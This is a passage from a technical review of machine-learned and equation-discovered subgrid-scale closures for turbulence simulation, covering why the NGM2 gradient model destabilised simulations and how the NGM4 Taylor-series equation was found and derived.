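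Closures are most useful for flows where DNS takes the most computation, which is also where training data are hardest to produce. Guan, Subel and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Learning physics-constrained subgrid-scale closures in the small-data regime*, using five forced flows at a Reynolds number of 20,000. Networks trained on 2,000 well-separated snapshots did well. Networks trained on 50 snapshots, from a DNS one fortieth as long, put far too much energy into the smallest eddies. Taking 2,000 snapshots from the same short DNS did not help, because consecutive snapshots were almost identical (a correlation of about 0.99).

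The small training sets lacked examples of flows in different orientations. Guan and colleagues illustrated this by training a network on a pair of counter-rotating vortices that moved around without turning. When they rotated the pair by 90 degrees, the network gave the wrong Π, although the correct answer was the old one rotated. They therefore added rotated copies of each snapshot to the training data, or built the symmetry into the network. They also tried adding a penalty to L for errors in the total enstrophy transfer. With any of these changes, 50 snapshots were enough for stable and more accurate simulations, though in offline tests the networks still performed worse than those trained on 40 times more data.

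Later work has further reduced the amount of data needed. Jakhar and colleagues mention newer methods that train a closure on the statistics of a DNS instead of its snapshots, but they say these methods can still suffer from the other two problems.

Opacity is the hardest of the three to measure. A network with 900,000 weights has no separate terms for a physicist to examine, so when a simulation fails it is hard to tell which part of the closure is at fault. Perezhogin, Adcroft and Zanna made some progress on this in *Generalizable neural-network parameterization of mesoscale eddies in idealized and global ocean models* (2025). When they gave a network only the velocity gradients at a single point, its output closely followed a short formula that Zanna and Thomas Bolton had published in 2020. But their final network also uses the eight neighbouring points, and they offer no formula for what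 those add.

Extrapolation has improved more. In the 2021 experiments, a network trained at a Reynolds number of 8,000 gave wrong spectra at 32,000 and 64,000. Guan and colleagues corrected this with transfer learning, keeping the first eight layers fixed and retraining the last two on 500 snapshots of the new flow. The retrained network performed as well as one trained from scratch on 50,000 snapshots. With extra layers to handle a finer grid, the method worked at a Reynolds number of 128,000, 16 times the original. It still requires a short DNS of each new flow.

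Perezhogin and colleagues avoided retraining for some changes by using dimensional analysis. A stress of this kind has the units of velocity squared, and a velocity gradient X has units of one over time, so with a grid spacing Δ they wrote

stress = Δ² |X|² × network(X/|X|).

The network handles only the pattern of the gradients, and the factor in front sets the size of the stress, as in NGM2. The researchers trained one network with this scaling and one without it on near-surface data from a global ocean simulation, filtered to a grid of 0.9 degrees, and tested both on a grid of 0.4 degrees. The ordinary network still placed the subgrid forcing well, with a pattern correlation of 0.85, but made it much too strong. Its R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for predicting the average, was −2.71. The scaled network had an R² of 0.87. The scaling also helped at greater depths and on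 coarser grids. It removes one common cause of failure but does not guarantee that a network will work in a different kind of flow.

### A formula from ocean-model data

An explicit formula seemed likely to help with all three problems, since it has few coefficients to fit and its terms can be inspected. In 2020 Laure Zanna and Thomas Bolton made the first attempt to learn one for the subgrid stress from data, in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of Ocean Mesoscale Closures*. They used simulations of an idealised ocean in which a steady wind drove two large gyres in a square basin, and the jet between them shed eddies. One version had a single layer of water on a 3.75-kilometre grid, and the other had 15 levels on a 7.5-kilometre grid. They took 1,000 snapshots four days apart, smoothed them with a Gaussian filter 30 kilometres wide and moved them to a 30-kilometre grid. They used half the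 snapshots for training and half for validation.

The quantity to predict was the force that the unresolved eddies exert on the resolved flow, which is −∇·τ in a fluid that does not pile up anywhere. Zanna and Bolton first offered the algorithm the velocities and their derivatives. It kept assembling the same combinations, so they rebuilt the list of candidate terms from those:

- vorticity, ω = ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y;
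- shearing, D = ∂u/∂y + ∂v/∂x;
- stretching, D̃ = ∂u/∂x − ∂v/∂y;
- divergence, σ = ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y.

Here u and v are the resolved eastward and northward velocities. The candidates were products of these quantities, differentiated so that each could only redistribute momentum. A relevance vector machine, a form of regression that discards terms with uncertain coefficients, then narrowed down the candidates.

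With the strictest setting, only one term survived, and it explained about 20 per cent of the variance of the force. A looser setting kept three terms for each direction and explained 55.6 per cent for the eastward force and 50.6 per cent for the northward. Six more terms would have raised this to as much as 80 per cent, but Zanna and Bolton preferred the shorter formula. Its six coefficients were similar, so they replaced them with a single number κ:

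force = κ ∇·[[ω² − ωD, ωD̃], [ωD̃, ω² + ωD]],  with κ = −4.87 × 10⁸ m².

The matrix is symmetric, as a stress must be, although the regression had treated the two directions separately.

Zanna and Bolton recognised the likeness to the nonlinear gradient model. Writing NGM2 in the same quantities, for a flow without divergence, gives

force = −(Δ²/24) ∇·[[q − ωD, ωD̃], [ωD̃, q + ωD]],  with q = ½(ω² + D² + D̃²).

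The only difference in form is that q replaces ω² on the diagonal. This changes both diagonal entries equally, so it acts only as a pressure. From the 15-level data, the regression found a five-term formula that contains q itself. *A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization* (2023) notes that this formula lacks NGM2's explicit dependence on the horizontal divergence. If the 30 kilometres is the standard deviation of the Gaussian, the Taylor series gives a coefficient of −4.5 × 10⁸ m², close to the single-layer result but only about half the 15-level one, −8.7 × 10⁸ m².

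In offline tests, the single-layer formula reproduced the average force and its variability well over most of the basin. A convolutional network trained on the same data was more accurate near the jet but less consistent elsewhere. Halving the training data made the network worse but not the formula, which supports the claim that formulas need less data.

The online test used a different model, a single layer of water on a 30-kilometre grid. At full strength, the formula made the simulation numerically unstable, while the network kept it stable but produced currents of around 10 metres per second. By trial and error, Zanna and Bolton got usable runs by multiplying the formula's output by 0.5 and the network's by 0.7. The weakened network brought the kinetic energy to within about 5 per cent of the high-resolution value. The weakened formula made up only about half the difference between a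 coarse run with no closure and the high-resolution value. Halving its output also meant that the formula no longer had the strength the regression had found in the data.

Zanna and Bolton did not identify the cause of the instability. They suggested that a deep network might be more stable than a short formula because it is more complex, and that more terms, a memory of past flow or some randomness might help the formula. They also noted that the formula adds or removes kinetic energy overall only where the flow has divergence, but did not connect this with the instability. Later versions of the formula do run stably in ocean models.

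### Evolving formulas in a two-layer ocean

The regression could choose only from terms that Zanna and Bolton had listed, and such a list grows rapidly with each higher derivative. In 2023 Andrew Ross, Zanna and three colleagues published a way around this using genetic programming. As Jakhar and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper, this method builds longer expressions by combining a few basic fields and operations. Linear regression then fits the coefficients. Ross and his colleagues adapted the search to include spatial derivatives and to look for further terms that fit the remaining error.

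Ross and his co-workers used a simulated test ocean with two layers of different density in a square 1,000 kilometres across. The fine grid had a spacing of 3.9 kilometres. The coarse grid had a spacing of 15.6 kilometres, too coarse to form realistic eddies of the main size, about 15 kilometres. One set-up produced round eddies and the other long jets, so a closure learned from one could be tested on the other. They ran 148 closures online and scored them on 19 measures, including energy spectra, long-term statistics and short forecasts.

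The networks with built-in physical constraints all ran stably and did well in the flow they were trained on, but poorly in the other flow. The new formula matched them in the training flow and beat both them and the traditional closures in the other flow. The choice of filter for the training data strongly affected the results.

This was good evidence that a learned formula could extrapolate better than the networks of the time, but it did not explain the earlier instability. The two-layer model damps the shortest waves at every time step, partly to keep simulations stable. Its equations and the formula tested in it also differ from Zanna and Bolton's. In early 2023, nobody had yet shown why a formula that agreed so well with stored data could make a running simulation unstable.

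## 2023 and 2024: why the learned equation failed

In June 2023 Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh, who later published the 2026 equation, proposed an explanation with Rambod Mojgani and Ashesh Chattopadhyay. They repeated Zanna and Bolton's search with fully resolved simulations and a much longer list of candidate terms, then examined how the resulting formula moved energy. The first version of their preprint also listed Laure Zanna as an author. In the final version, published in the *Journal of Advances in Modeling Earth Systems* in July 2024, the other five thank her for discussions.

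### How a relevance vector machine chooses terms

Both searches used the relevance vector machine, a type of regression that Michael Tipping introduced in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine* (2001). The user first supplies a library of candidate terms. For a subgrid stress, each candidate is a formula in the resolved velocities, such as (∂ū/∂x)². The program evaluates every candidate at every grid point of the filtered DNS and stores the results as the columns φ₁, φ₂, … of a matrix Φ. The true values of one stress component at the same points form a vector s. The task is to find coefficients c, most of them zero, for which

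s ≈ Φc = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …

Least-squares regression finds the c that minimises ‖s − Φc‖², the sum of squared errors over all points. On its own, it would give nearly every candidate a non-zero coefficient, because even an irrelevant term can slightly reduce the error. The relevance vector machine therefore also estimates each coefficient's uncertainty. Before the fit, it assigns each coefficient a bell curve of plausible values centred on zero. The data shift and narrow this curve, so that its centre gives the fitted coefficient and its width gives the uncertainty. If two candidates have nearly the same pattern, both curves stay wide, because raising one coefficient and lowering the other barely changes the fit.

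The search then runs in a loop:

1. Fit the coefficients of all the terms still in the library.
2. Calculate the uncertainty of each coefficient.
3. Remove every term whose uncertainty is above a threshold, α.
4. Refit the remaining terms, and stop when every uncertainty is below α.

Refitting matters because removing some terms changes the coefficients and uncertainties of the others. In Tipping's approach, the program also adjusts the width of each starting curve to fit the data. *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning* proves that for some terms the best width has the same effect as deleting the term.

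Jakhar and colleagues had to rescale every column of the library to have an average of zero and a variance of one, because taking eight derivatives of a wave with wavenumber 32 multiplies its amplitude by 32⁸, or about a trillion. They also used the condition ∇·ū = 0 to delete duplicate terms. For example, ∂v̄/∂y always equals −∂ū/∂x, so no regression could distinguish them.

The method's main attraction is that it needs little data. Mojgani, Chattopadhyay and Hassanzadeh had already used it in *Discovery of interpretable structural model errors* (2021) to find missing or incorrect terms in models of a chaotic one-dimensional system. *Rapid Bayesian identification of sparse nonlinear dynamics from scarce and noisy data* (2024) describes performance on such data as the key strength of this kind of Bayesian regression.

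The user still has to choose α. A higher threshold allows more uncertainty, so the search keeps more terms and the fit improves. Jakhar and colleagues ran the search at many values of α and plotted the pattern correlation between the predicted and true stress for each. At low values the search kept no terms. The correlation then jumped to above 0.8 or 0.9 with one or two terms, and rose slowly towards 1 as the number of terms grew exponentially. Statisticians call this plot an L-curve. Beyond its elbow, extra terms add little accuracy, so the researchers took their equation from there.

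Some curves had two elbows, and Jakhar and colleagues had to judge which to use. For the stress in two-dimensional turbulence, one elbow came where the first term appeared and the other where the second did. They chose the second because the results were stable beyond it. Two of the three curves for the heat flux in convection also had two elbows, and there they chose the first, the only one that appeared in all three cases. In both choices, they favoured equations that recurred from flow to flow.

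### One equation from six flows

Three of the test flows were two-dimensional turbulence in a square domain whose opposite edges join up. Two had a Reynolds number of 20,000; one was stirred at wavenumber 4, which produced mostly large structures, and the other at wavenumber 25 in both directions, which produced small ones. The third was stirred at wavenumber 4 and had a Reynolds number of 100,000. The LES grids had between 32 and 256 points per side, and even the coarsest grid used for each flow captured at least 80 per cent of the kinetic energy.

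The other three flows were Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a fluid overturns between a warm floor and a cooler ceiling. The unresolved eddies then carry heat as well as momentum, so the simulation needs a second closure for the subgrid heat flux,

J_i = ⟨u_i θ⟩ − ū_i θ̄,

where θ is the temperature relative to that of a fluid at rest. The cases differed in the Rayleigh number, which measures how strongly the heating drives the flow (1 million or 40 million), and in the Prandtl number, the ratio of viscosity to heat diffusion (7 or 100). The grid points were unevenly spaced in the vertical, where a filter would have introduced large errors, so the team filtered only in the horizontal.

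The library had 546 candidate terms for the stress and 614 for the heat flux. Each was a product of up to two factors, and each factor was a resolved velocity or temperature, or one of its derivatives, possibly squared. The derivatives went up to eighth order in total. The library included the terms that Zanna and Bolton had used and the ingredients of Smagorinsky's eddy viscosity. It also included products of second derivatives, which make up the Δ⁴ term of the Taylor series, so the algorithm already had every term of the 2026 equation available in 2023.

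Jakhar and colleagues used 100 snapshots for training and 20 for testing, and searched separately for each component of the stress and heat flux. A single training snapshot gave practically the same result, which is plausible because one snapshot on a grid with 128 points a side supplies 16,384 equations for at most 546 unknown coefficients.

For each kind of flow, the search returned the same formula with three of the four filters. In two-dimensional turbulence, the first stress component was

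τ_11 = Δ² [a (∂ū/∂x)² + b (∂ū/∂y)²],

and the other components followed the same pattern. The six coefficients, which the regression had fitted separately, were nearly equal. The formula was NGM2. In convection, where the filter acted in only one direction, the search found the one-directional version of NGM2 for the stress and the matching formula for the heat flux, J_i = (Δ²/12)(∂ū_i/∂x)(∂θ̄/∂x), again with slightly different fitted coefficients. The table gives the average fitted value of N for each filter, where the coefficient is Δ²/N:

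| Filter | N from the Taylor series | Turbulence stirred at wavenumber 4 | Turbulence stirred at wavenumber 25 | Convection, stress | Convection, heat flux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 12 | 11.72 at both Reynolds numbers | 11.26 | 10.62 to 11.02 | 9.46 to 11.12 |
| Box (plain average) | 12 | 11.37 and 11.38 | 10.95 | 9.85 to 10.35 | 9.05 to 9.68 |
| Gaussian, then box | 6 | 5.73 at both Reynolds numbers | 5.46 | 5.27 to 5.30 | 4.65 to 5.32 |

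In turbulence, the pattern correlation between the predicted and true stress was 0.98 or 0.99. In convection with the Gaussian filter, the correlation averaged 0.89 to 0.95 for the stress and 0.83 to 0.92 for the heat flux.

The coefficient in the Taylor series depends only on the filter, which explains why flows with different dynamics gave nearly the same values. The coefficient is Δ²/12 for both a Gaussian filter and a box filter, so applying a Gaussian and then a box gives the sum, Δ²/6.

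Every fitted value of N is below the theoretical one, so the fitted coefficients are all slightly too large. Jakhar and colleagues linked the difference to the Δ⁴ terms that NGM2 omits, because the coefficients moved closer to the theory as the filter width shrank. NGM2 underestimates the stress for a smooth wave, and a regression can compensate by raising the coefficient. The coefficients were 2 to 7 per cent too large with the Gaussian filter in two-dimensional turbulence. The missing terms therefore affected the fit only by slightly raising the coefficient of another term.

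Jakhar and colleagues also had to rule out a numerical artefact, because products of velocity gradients resemble the errors that arise when a computer approximates a derivative by the difference between neighbouring grid points. They avoided those errors by representing each field as a sum of waves or polynomials and calculating derivatives from that. They found the same equations after removing another source of error, in which short waves appear on the grid as long ones. They also found the same equations when they repeated the search on smoothed data that they had not moved to a coarse grid.

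### Why a good fit was not enough

Since the regression minimises squared error, it favours whichever terms account for most of the stress. In one dimension, with a Gaussian filter, the Taylor series is

τ = (Δ²/12)(∂ū/∂x)² + (Δ⁴/288)(∂²ū/∂x²)² + …

For a sine wave four filter widths long, the second term is about a tenth the size of the first, so it contributes about a hundredth as much to the squared error. Turbulence also contains shorter waves, but they are weaker. A pattern correlation of 0.99 means that NGM2 leaves about 2 per cent of the variance of the stress unexplained, so the remaining candidates together could improve the fit by no more than that.

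In two dimensions, NGM2 contributes nothing to the energy transfer, so the unexplained 2 per cent accounts for all of it. A score based on the stress alone therefore gives little weight to the part that transfers energy.

Jakhar and colleagues tested whether a smaller library based on physical principles would change the result. In two dimensions, the stress must be a combination of three basic tensors if it depends only on the local strain rate and rotation of the resolved flow: a uniform pressure, the strain rate itself, and a product of strain and rotation. The strain-rate tensor would act as an eddy viscosity, and the product is NGM2 without its pressure-like part. The regression kept the product and discarded the other two. It did the same when the team split the tensors into separate entries.

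The regression rejects the strain rate because of the same property of NGM2. Since the NGM2 stress does no work, a least-squares fit of the whole tensor gives the strain rate a coefficient of minus the average of P, divided by the average of S_ij S_ij. In the average of P, backscatter at some points offsets forward transfer at others. A flow could therefore have strong energy transfer in both directions, yet adding the strain rate would barely improve the fit.

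Since the Taylor series is not specific to turbulence, Jakhar and colleagues argue that a search based on squared error should find its leading term in other systems too, whenever the library contains the necessary terms. If so, a physicist could have written down the equation without any data.

The exception was the sharp spectral filter, which deletes all waves shorter than a limit and for which the Taylor series does not exist. With this filter, the search found no short equation that held across the flows and grids. The pattern correlation stayed below 0.4, and adding terms did not help. Jakhar and colleagues suspect that their library could not represent this filter's stress, which has much smaller and weaker features. Guan and colleagues' convolutional networks had also failed to learn from data produced with the filter, but Ross and colleagues succeeded with a softened version that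 fades out the short waves gradually.

### What happened in the simulations

Jakhar and colleagues then ran large-eddy simulations with the discovered closures. All six flows became unstable on every grid tested. Short waves appeared and grew until the simulation failed.

The usual offline tests had not revealed the problem. The spectrum of the NGM2 stress matched the true one even at short wavelengths. In the journal version, Jakhar and colleagues (2024) report that NGM2's enstrophy transfer in two-dimensional turbulence had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true values, and at least 0.93 at points where enstrophy returned to the resolved flow. They could not calculate a correlation for the energy transfer because NGM2's value was zero everywhere. The missing energy transfer was the only defect their tests found in two-dimensional turbulence, and they called it "likely the reason" for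 the instability.

Jakhar and colleagues were right to be cautious, because they had not run the more direct test of restoring the missing transfer and checking whether the simulation then became stable. Their proposed cause also leaves a step unexplained. A stress that does no work cannot add kinetic energy to the resolved flow, so the growing ripples must have got their energy from elsewhere. NGM2 can still move energy between resolved eddies of different sizes, and it acts as a negative viscosity along the directions in which the flow stretches, which could add energy to the shortest waves. But Jakhar and colleagues did not trace that process in their simulations.

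Missing kinetic energy transfer cannot be the whole explanation. In convection, NGM2 did transfer kinetic energy because the team filtered only in the horizontal, and the correlation with the true transfer was 0.79 to 0.99. NGM2 was weaker on potential energy, the energy stored in the arrangement of warm and cool fluid. The subgrid transfer of potential energy is proportional to the vertical heat flux J_z. NGM2's overall correlation with the true potential energy transfer was 0.76 to 0.98, but the correlation at backscatter points was only 0.15 to 0.76. At the higher Rayleigh and Prandtl numbers, the backscatter correlation stayed close to 0.4 on all three grids. Errors in backscatter had also accompanied instability in the group's experiments with neural networks. Jakhar and colleagues concluded that NGM2 may fail for different reasons in different flows and that the problem needed more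 study.

### Which stress is the true one

Another difficulty, which better regression could not solve, was that the "true" stress depends on the filter. Applying a box filter after a Gaussian roughly doubles the stress, and the sharp spectral filter changes its whole pattern.

To find out why, Jakhar and colleagues calculated the Leonard, cross and Reynolds stresses separately. They used a version of this split that Massimo Germano had proposed in 1986, because two of the three parts in Leonard's original version changed if an observer moved past the flow at constant speed. With u = ū + u′, and angle brackets for the filter, the parts are

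- the Leonard stress, ⟨ū_i ū_j⟩ − ⟨ū_i⟩⟨ū_j⟩;
- the cross stress, ⟨ū_i u′_j⟩ + ⟨u′_i ū_j⟩ − ⟨ū_i⟩⟨u′_j⟩ − ⟨u′_i⟩⟨ū_j⟩;
- the Reynolds stress, ⟨u′_i u′_j⟩ − ⟨u′_i⟩⟨u′_j⟩.

A Gaussian filter weakens waves without deleting them, so part of every eddy remains in ū and the rest goes into u′. If the filter multiplies a single sine wave by g, the Leonard, cross and Reynolds stresses make up g², 2g(1 − g) and (1 − g)² of the total. A wave four filter widths long has a g of about 0.90, which gives shares of 81, 18 and 1 per cent. For a wave two filter widths long, the shares are 44, 45 and 11 per cent.

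The simulations followed this pattern. With the Gaussian and box filters, the Leonard stress was usually the largest part and the Reynolds stress the smallest, though the Reynolds stress became more important as the filter widened. A correlation of 0.99 is therefore weaker evidence about unresolved eddies, because much of the "subgrid" stress that NGM2 reproduces so well comes from the resolved velocities interacting with each other.

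With the sharp spectral filter, filtering a second time changes nothing, so ⟨ū⟩ = ū and ⟨u′⟩ = 0. Much of the smooth, large-scale pattern disappears from the two parts other than the Reynolds stress. In the example Jakhar and colleagues examined, only the Reynolds stress still had coherent structures.

Researchers training a closure for a climate model may leave out most of the effect if they calculate only the Reynolds stress from their high-resolution data, which would make the closure too weak. Which part is largest can also vary. Jakhar and colleagues cite simulations of the tropics at a resolution of 3 kilometres, in which the Reynolds stress dominated the vertical transport of eastward momentum and the Leonard stress dominated the horizontal transport.

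### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy was to change what the search minimises. Jakhar and colleagues suggested adding penalties for errors in the transfer of energy or enstrophy, as Guan and colleagues had done when training networks on small datasets. The relevance vector machine may be difficult to adapt because it is built around squared error, but genetic programming and related methods can use other measures.

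Schneider (2024) explained in *equation discovery for subgrid scale closures*, an editor's summary for the journal, that such penalties could help by forcing the search to include higher-order terms that have little effect on the squared error.

But squared error may not have been the main problem. The convolutional network of Guan and colleagues had minimised essentially the same error and still produced stable, accurate simulations. The network had learned its own building blocks, whereas the regression had to choose terms from a fixed library and keep its equation short. A later analysis found that the network's building blocks were filters that pick out long, short or intermediate waves. Jakhar and colleagues therefore proposed taking candidate terms from trained networks. They also suggested adding terms that depend on the flow's past, since some theories of unresolved motion require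 a closure to have memory.

The researchers also suggested reconsidering which quantities to plot when choosing how many terms to keep. This would leave the regression and the library unchanged. The L-curve had selected NGM2 because they had plotted the correlation of the stress, which cannot reveal a missing energy transfer. With a different measure, an equation that had looked unnecessarily long might turn out to be the shortest acceptable one.

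Some researchers had begun to avoid the "true" stress. They learned a correction from the differences between a coarse and a fine simulation, either in the flow itself after a short time or in its long-term statistics. Such a correction has to work over time, and using long-term statistics does not require choosing a filter for the training data. However, numerical errors also build up during the runs and can make the learned equation harder to interpret.

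The group soon had evidence that a longer formula could work. *Learning Stable and Generalizable Closed-form Equations for Geophysical Turbulence*, a conference abstract from March 2024, reports that simulations were stable when the formula included higher-order terms from the Taylor series. These simulations performed at least as well as those with traditional closures, and the formula captured the transfer of energy both to small eddies and back from them.

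## 2025 to February 2026: a new selection rule and the equation it found

In September 2025, Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh released the results of a new search. They used the relevance vector machine again, but gave it more candidate terms and changed the rule for accepting an equation. The equation they accepted, which they call NGM4, is NGM2 plus the Δ⁴ term of the Taylor series.

### A longer list of candidates

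Jakhar and colleagues expanded the library from 546 terms to 930. They let the earlier products of velocities and their derivatives include another factor, the material derivative of the vorticity or of a component of the strain rate. A material derivative is the rate at which a quantity changes for an observer drifting with the flow.

They added it because of the Mori–Zwanzig formalism, a theory from statistical physics. In this theory, eliminating some of a system's variables generally makes the equations for the remaining variables depend on their past as well as their present. A material derivative gives a closure only a very short memory, since it compares the flow now with the flow an instant ago.

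High derivatives also required more precise arithmetic. On a grid with 512 points a side, the shortest waves have a wavenumber of 256, and taking eight derivatives multiplies their amplitude by 256⁸, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so rounding errors in the short waves could become larger than the true result. Jakhar and colleagues therefore calculated the derivatives with arbitrary-precision software, which keeps as many digits as the user chooses.

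They searched separately for each of the three stress components in four test flows, on several LES grids, with as many snapshots as before. This time they used only the Gaussian filter.

### Choosing by energy transfer

In the earlier study, the team chose among the equations by the pattern correlation of the stress alone, which led them to NGM2. The new rule also includes the correlation of the energy transfer P as a whole, and separate correlations for forward transfer and backscatter. The separate scores matter because a closure that acts as friction may partly match the forward transfer but have no backscatter.

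This rule moves the elbow of the L-curve to NGM4, which includes products of second derivatives and has a stress correlation above 0.99. NGM2 fails the new test completely because it transfers no energy in two dimensions. The energy transfer appears only when products of second derivatives enter the equation. Raising the threshold α further adds products of third derivatives, which gives NGM6. Jakhar and colleagues found the same pattern in all four flows and on every grid.

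Choosing the elbow still takes some judgement. The researchers rejected NGM6 at this stage because it improved the correlations only negligibly, yet they describe its energy transfer as noticeably better than NGM4's. Someone who cared most about energy transfer could reasonably have chosen NGM6, the longer equation.

The regression still minimised the squared error in the stress and removed terms with uncertain coefficients, as it had in 2023. The researchers considered the energy transfer only afterwards, when they applied the new rule to choose among the equations the regression had produced. They had therefore followed the suggestion to change the measure plotted on the L-curve, rather than the more thorough change Schneider had described, which was to penalise energy errors within the fit itself.

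The fitting procedure produces NGM2 at a low threshold and NGM4 at a higher one, whether or not anyone calculates P. The new rule changed which of these equations the researchers accepted. A reader of the University of Chicago's account could easily conclude that the algorithm had learned from the energy transfer, because the account describes how the researchers noticed the missing energy flow and "asked the AI to incorporate this piece of physics into its discovery". The abstract of the version that Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh published in 2026, *Analytical and AI-Discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-Scale Closure*, could also be misread, because it describes the additional terms as emerging only when the energy transfer is considered.

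A fit to the stress alone could find the extra term because, in a smooth flow, that term is the largest part of the stress that NGM2 leaves out. The regression therefore tends to recover the terms of the Taylor series from largest to smallest, and the researchers have to decide where to stop.

*Learning Stable and Generalizable Closed-form Equations for Geophysical Turbulence* had reported stable simulations 18 months before the preprint. When the researchers published the selection rule, they therefore already knew that an equation of this kind worked, which gave them other evidence about where to stop.

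### The equation

NGM4 gives the subgrid stress as

τ_ij = (Δ²/12) (∂ū_i/∂x_k)(∂ū_j/∂x_k) + (Δ⁴/288) (∂²ū_i/∂x_k∂x_l)(∂²ū_j/∂x_k∂x_l),

summed over k and l. Writing ū and v̄ for the eastward and northward velocities, the first component is

τ_11 = (Δ²/12) [(∂ū/∂x)² + (∂ū/∂y)²] + (Δ⁴/288) [(∂²ū/∂x²)² + 2(∂²ū/∂x∂y)² + (∂²ū/∂y²)²].

The component τ_22 has the same form with v̄ in place of ū, and in τ_12 each square becomes a product of a derivative of ū and the matching derivative of v̄.

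The stress component τ_11 is the variance of the eastward velocity within the region the filter averages over. The Δ² term estimates this variance as if the velocity changed at a constant rate across the region. The Δ⁴ term adds the variance that comes from curvature, where the rate of change varies. Both terms are sums of squares, so the formula never gives a negative variance.

NGM6 adds a third term, a product of third derivatives:

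(Δ⁶/10,368) (∂³ū_i/∂x_k∂x_l∂x_m)(∂³ū_j/∂x_k∂x_l∂x_m).

The series continues in the same way. Its nth term is a product of nth derivatives, with the coefficient (Δ²/12)ⁿ/n!.

A simple flow shows how the Δ⁴ term transfers energy when the Δ² term cannot. Suppose that

u = ax + ½cy² and v = −ay.

This is a jet running east or west, with a curved velocity profile whose sharpness depends on c. If a is positive, a larger flow stretches the jet along its length and squeezes it from the sides. The two effects balance, so fluid does not pile up anywhere. Filtering only adds a constant to u, so its derivatives do not change.

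At the centre of the jet, where y = 0, the strain rate has the components S_11 = a and S_22 = −a, and S_12 is zero. NGM2 gives τ_11 = τ_22 = a²Δ²/12. The energy transfer from τ_11 is the opposite of that from τ_22, so the total is zero. The Δ⁴ term adds c²Δ⁴/288 to τ_11 and nothing to τ_22, which gives

P = −ac²Δ⁴/288.

This result is exact for this flow because every derivative beyond the second is zero. When a is positive, the large flow stretches and thins the jet, P is negative, and the jet returns energy to the large flow, much as stretched vortices do in Eyink's account of the inverse cascade. When a is negative, the large flow compresses the jet along its length and the transfer reverses. The same term can therefore represent energy transfer in both directions without an eddy viscosity that changes sign.

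### The derivation by hand

Jakhar and colleagues also derived the equation by hand, by continuing the Taylor series that gives NGM2. In one dimension this takes only a few more lines. Let m be the average of r² under the filter's weights, which is Δ²/12. For a Gaussian, the average of r⁴ is 3m², and the averages of all odd powers are zero. Averaging the Taylor series of a smooth function a then gives

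ā = a + (m/2) a″ + (m²/8) a⁽⁴⁾ + …

where a⁽⁴⁾ is the fourth derivative. Setting a = u and squaring the result gives

ū² = u² + m u u″ + (m²/4) [(u″)² + u u⁽⁴⁾] + …

Setting a = u² instead gives

⟨u²⟩ = u² + m [(u′)² + u u″] + (m²/4) [3(u″)² + 4u′u‴ + u u⁽⁴⁾] + …

Every term that contains u itself, rather than its derivatives, cancels in the difference:

τ = m(u′)² + m² [½(u″)² + u′u‴] + …

This formula still contains the unfiltered velocity. Replacing u′ with ū′ changes the Δ⁴ terms, which now matter. The series for ā, applied to u′, gives u′ = ū′ − (m/2)ū‴ to the accuracy needed, so

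m(u′)² = m(ū′)² − m²ū′ū‴ + …

The extra piece exactly cancels the term m²u′u‴, which leaves

τ = m(ū′)² + ½m²(ū″)² = (Δ²/12)(ū′)² + (Δ⁴/288)(ū″)².

A two-dimensional Gaussian is the product of two one-dimensional ones, so the same steps work in each direction and give the full equation.

The cancellation depends on the shape of the filter. A box filter with the same average of r² has a smaller average of r⁴, Δ⁴/80 instead of Δ⁴/48. Its Δ⁴ term, (Δ⁴/720)[(ū″)² − 2ū′ū‴], includes a product of first and third derivatives. NGM2 is the same for both filters, but NGM4 is specific to the Gaussian, so the claim that the closure applies to different flows does not extend to different filters.

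### Why nothing needs tuning

Like the 12 in NGM2, the 288 comes from the filter's shape and the Taylor series, so neither number changes with the flow. An LES contains no DNS velocity to smooth, so its user has to decide what filter width the coarse grid represents. The Chicago group's convention is twice the grid spacing. Doubling that width would multiply the Δ² term by 4 and the Δ⁴ term by 16. The claim by Jakhar and colleagues that the resolution determines the coefficients therefore holds only once the user has fixed the ratio of filter width to grid spacing.

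The regression, unlike the derivation, had to estimate the coefficients from data. Each component of NGM4 has five separate terms in the library, so the search had to fit 15 coefficients. In their 2023 paper, Jakhar and colleagues printed the fitted coefficients next to the theoretical ones. The main text of the 2025 preprint gives only the theoretical values, which makes it harder to judge how closely the data alone would have determined the Δ⁴ coefficient. The group's open-source solver, envfluids' *Py2D*, offers all three gradient models as options, called GM2, GM4 and GM6.

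The equation has no eddy-viscosity term, although the library contained the strain rate. As in 2023, forward transfer and backscatter largely offset each other, so adding the strain rate would barely have improved the fit. The library could express a constant eddy viscosity but not Smagorinsky's, which contains a square root, so the search did not test every form of eddy viscosity.

The memory terms never appeared either, likely in part because the stress depends on the velocity at a single moment. With a Gaussian filter, the resolved flow at that moment already contains most of the information, and NGM4 leaves at most about 2 per cent of the stress variance for other terms to explain. The material derivative of vorticity is also a weak candidate in two dimensions, because a fluid parcel's vorticity barely changes as it moves.

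The preprint concludes that the Taylor series is the best representation of both the stress and the energy transfer. This conclusion applies only to the formulas in the library. The search could not have found a closure that depends on distant parts of the flow, or on the flow's history over a longer time, and such a closure might do better.

### How much of a single wave the series recovers

A single sine wave, u = sin kx, shows where the series works. The exact answer is available because a Gaussian filter multiplies a wave of wavenumber k by exp(−k²Δ²/24). If s = Δ²k²/12, the resolved wave is

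ū = e^(−s/2) sin kx.

The square of the original wave is ½ − ½ cos 2kx. Filtering leaves the constant alone and multiplies the cosine by e^(−2s). Subtracting ū² gives the true stress,

τ = ½(1 − e^(−s))(1 + e^(−s) cos 2kx),

whose average over the wave is ½(1 − e^(−s)).

The average stress from NGM2 is ½se^(−s), and the Δ⁴ term adds ½(s²/2)e^(−s). Dividing by the true average gives the fraction that each closure recovers:

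- NGM2: s/(eˢ − 1)
- NGM4: (s + s²/2)/(eˢ − 1)
- NGM6: (s + s²/2 + s³/6)/(eˢ − 1)

The numerators are the first terms of the series for eˢ − 1, so the full series recovers all of the average stress for a wave of any length. Each term is positive, so stopping early always underestimates the average stress. The shortest wave that fits on the LES grid along either axis is one filter width long, so Δk = 2π.

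| Wavelength, in filter widths | Δk | NGM2 | NGM4 | NGM6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | π/2 | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
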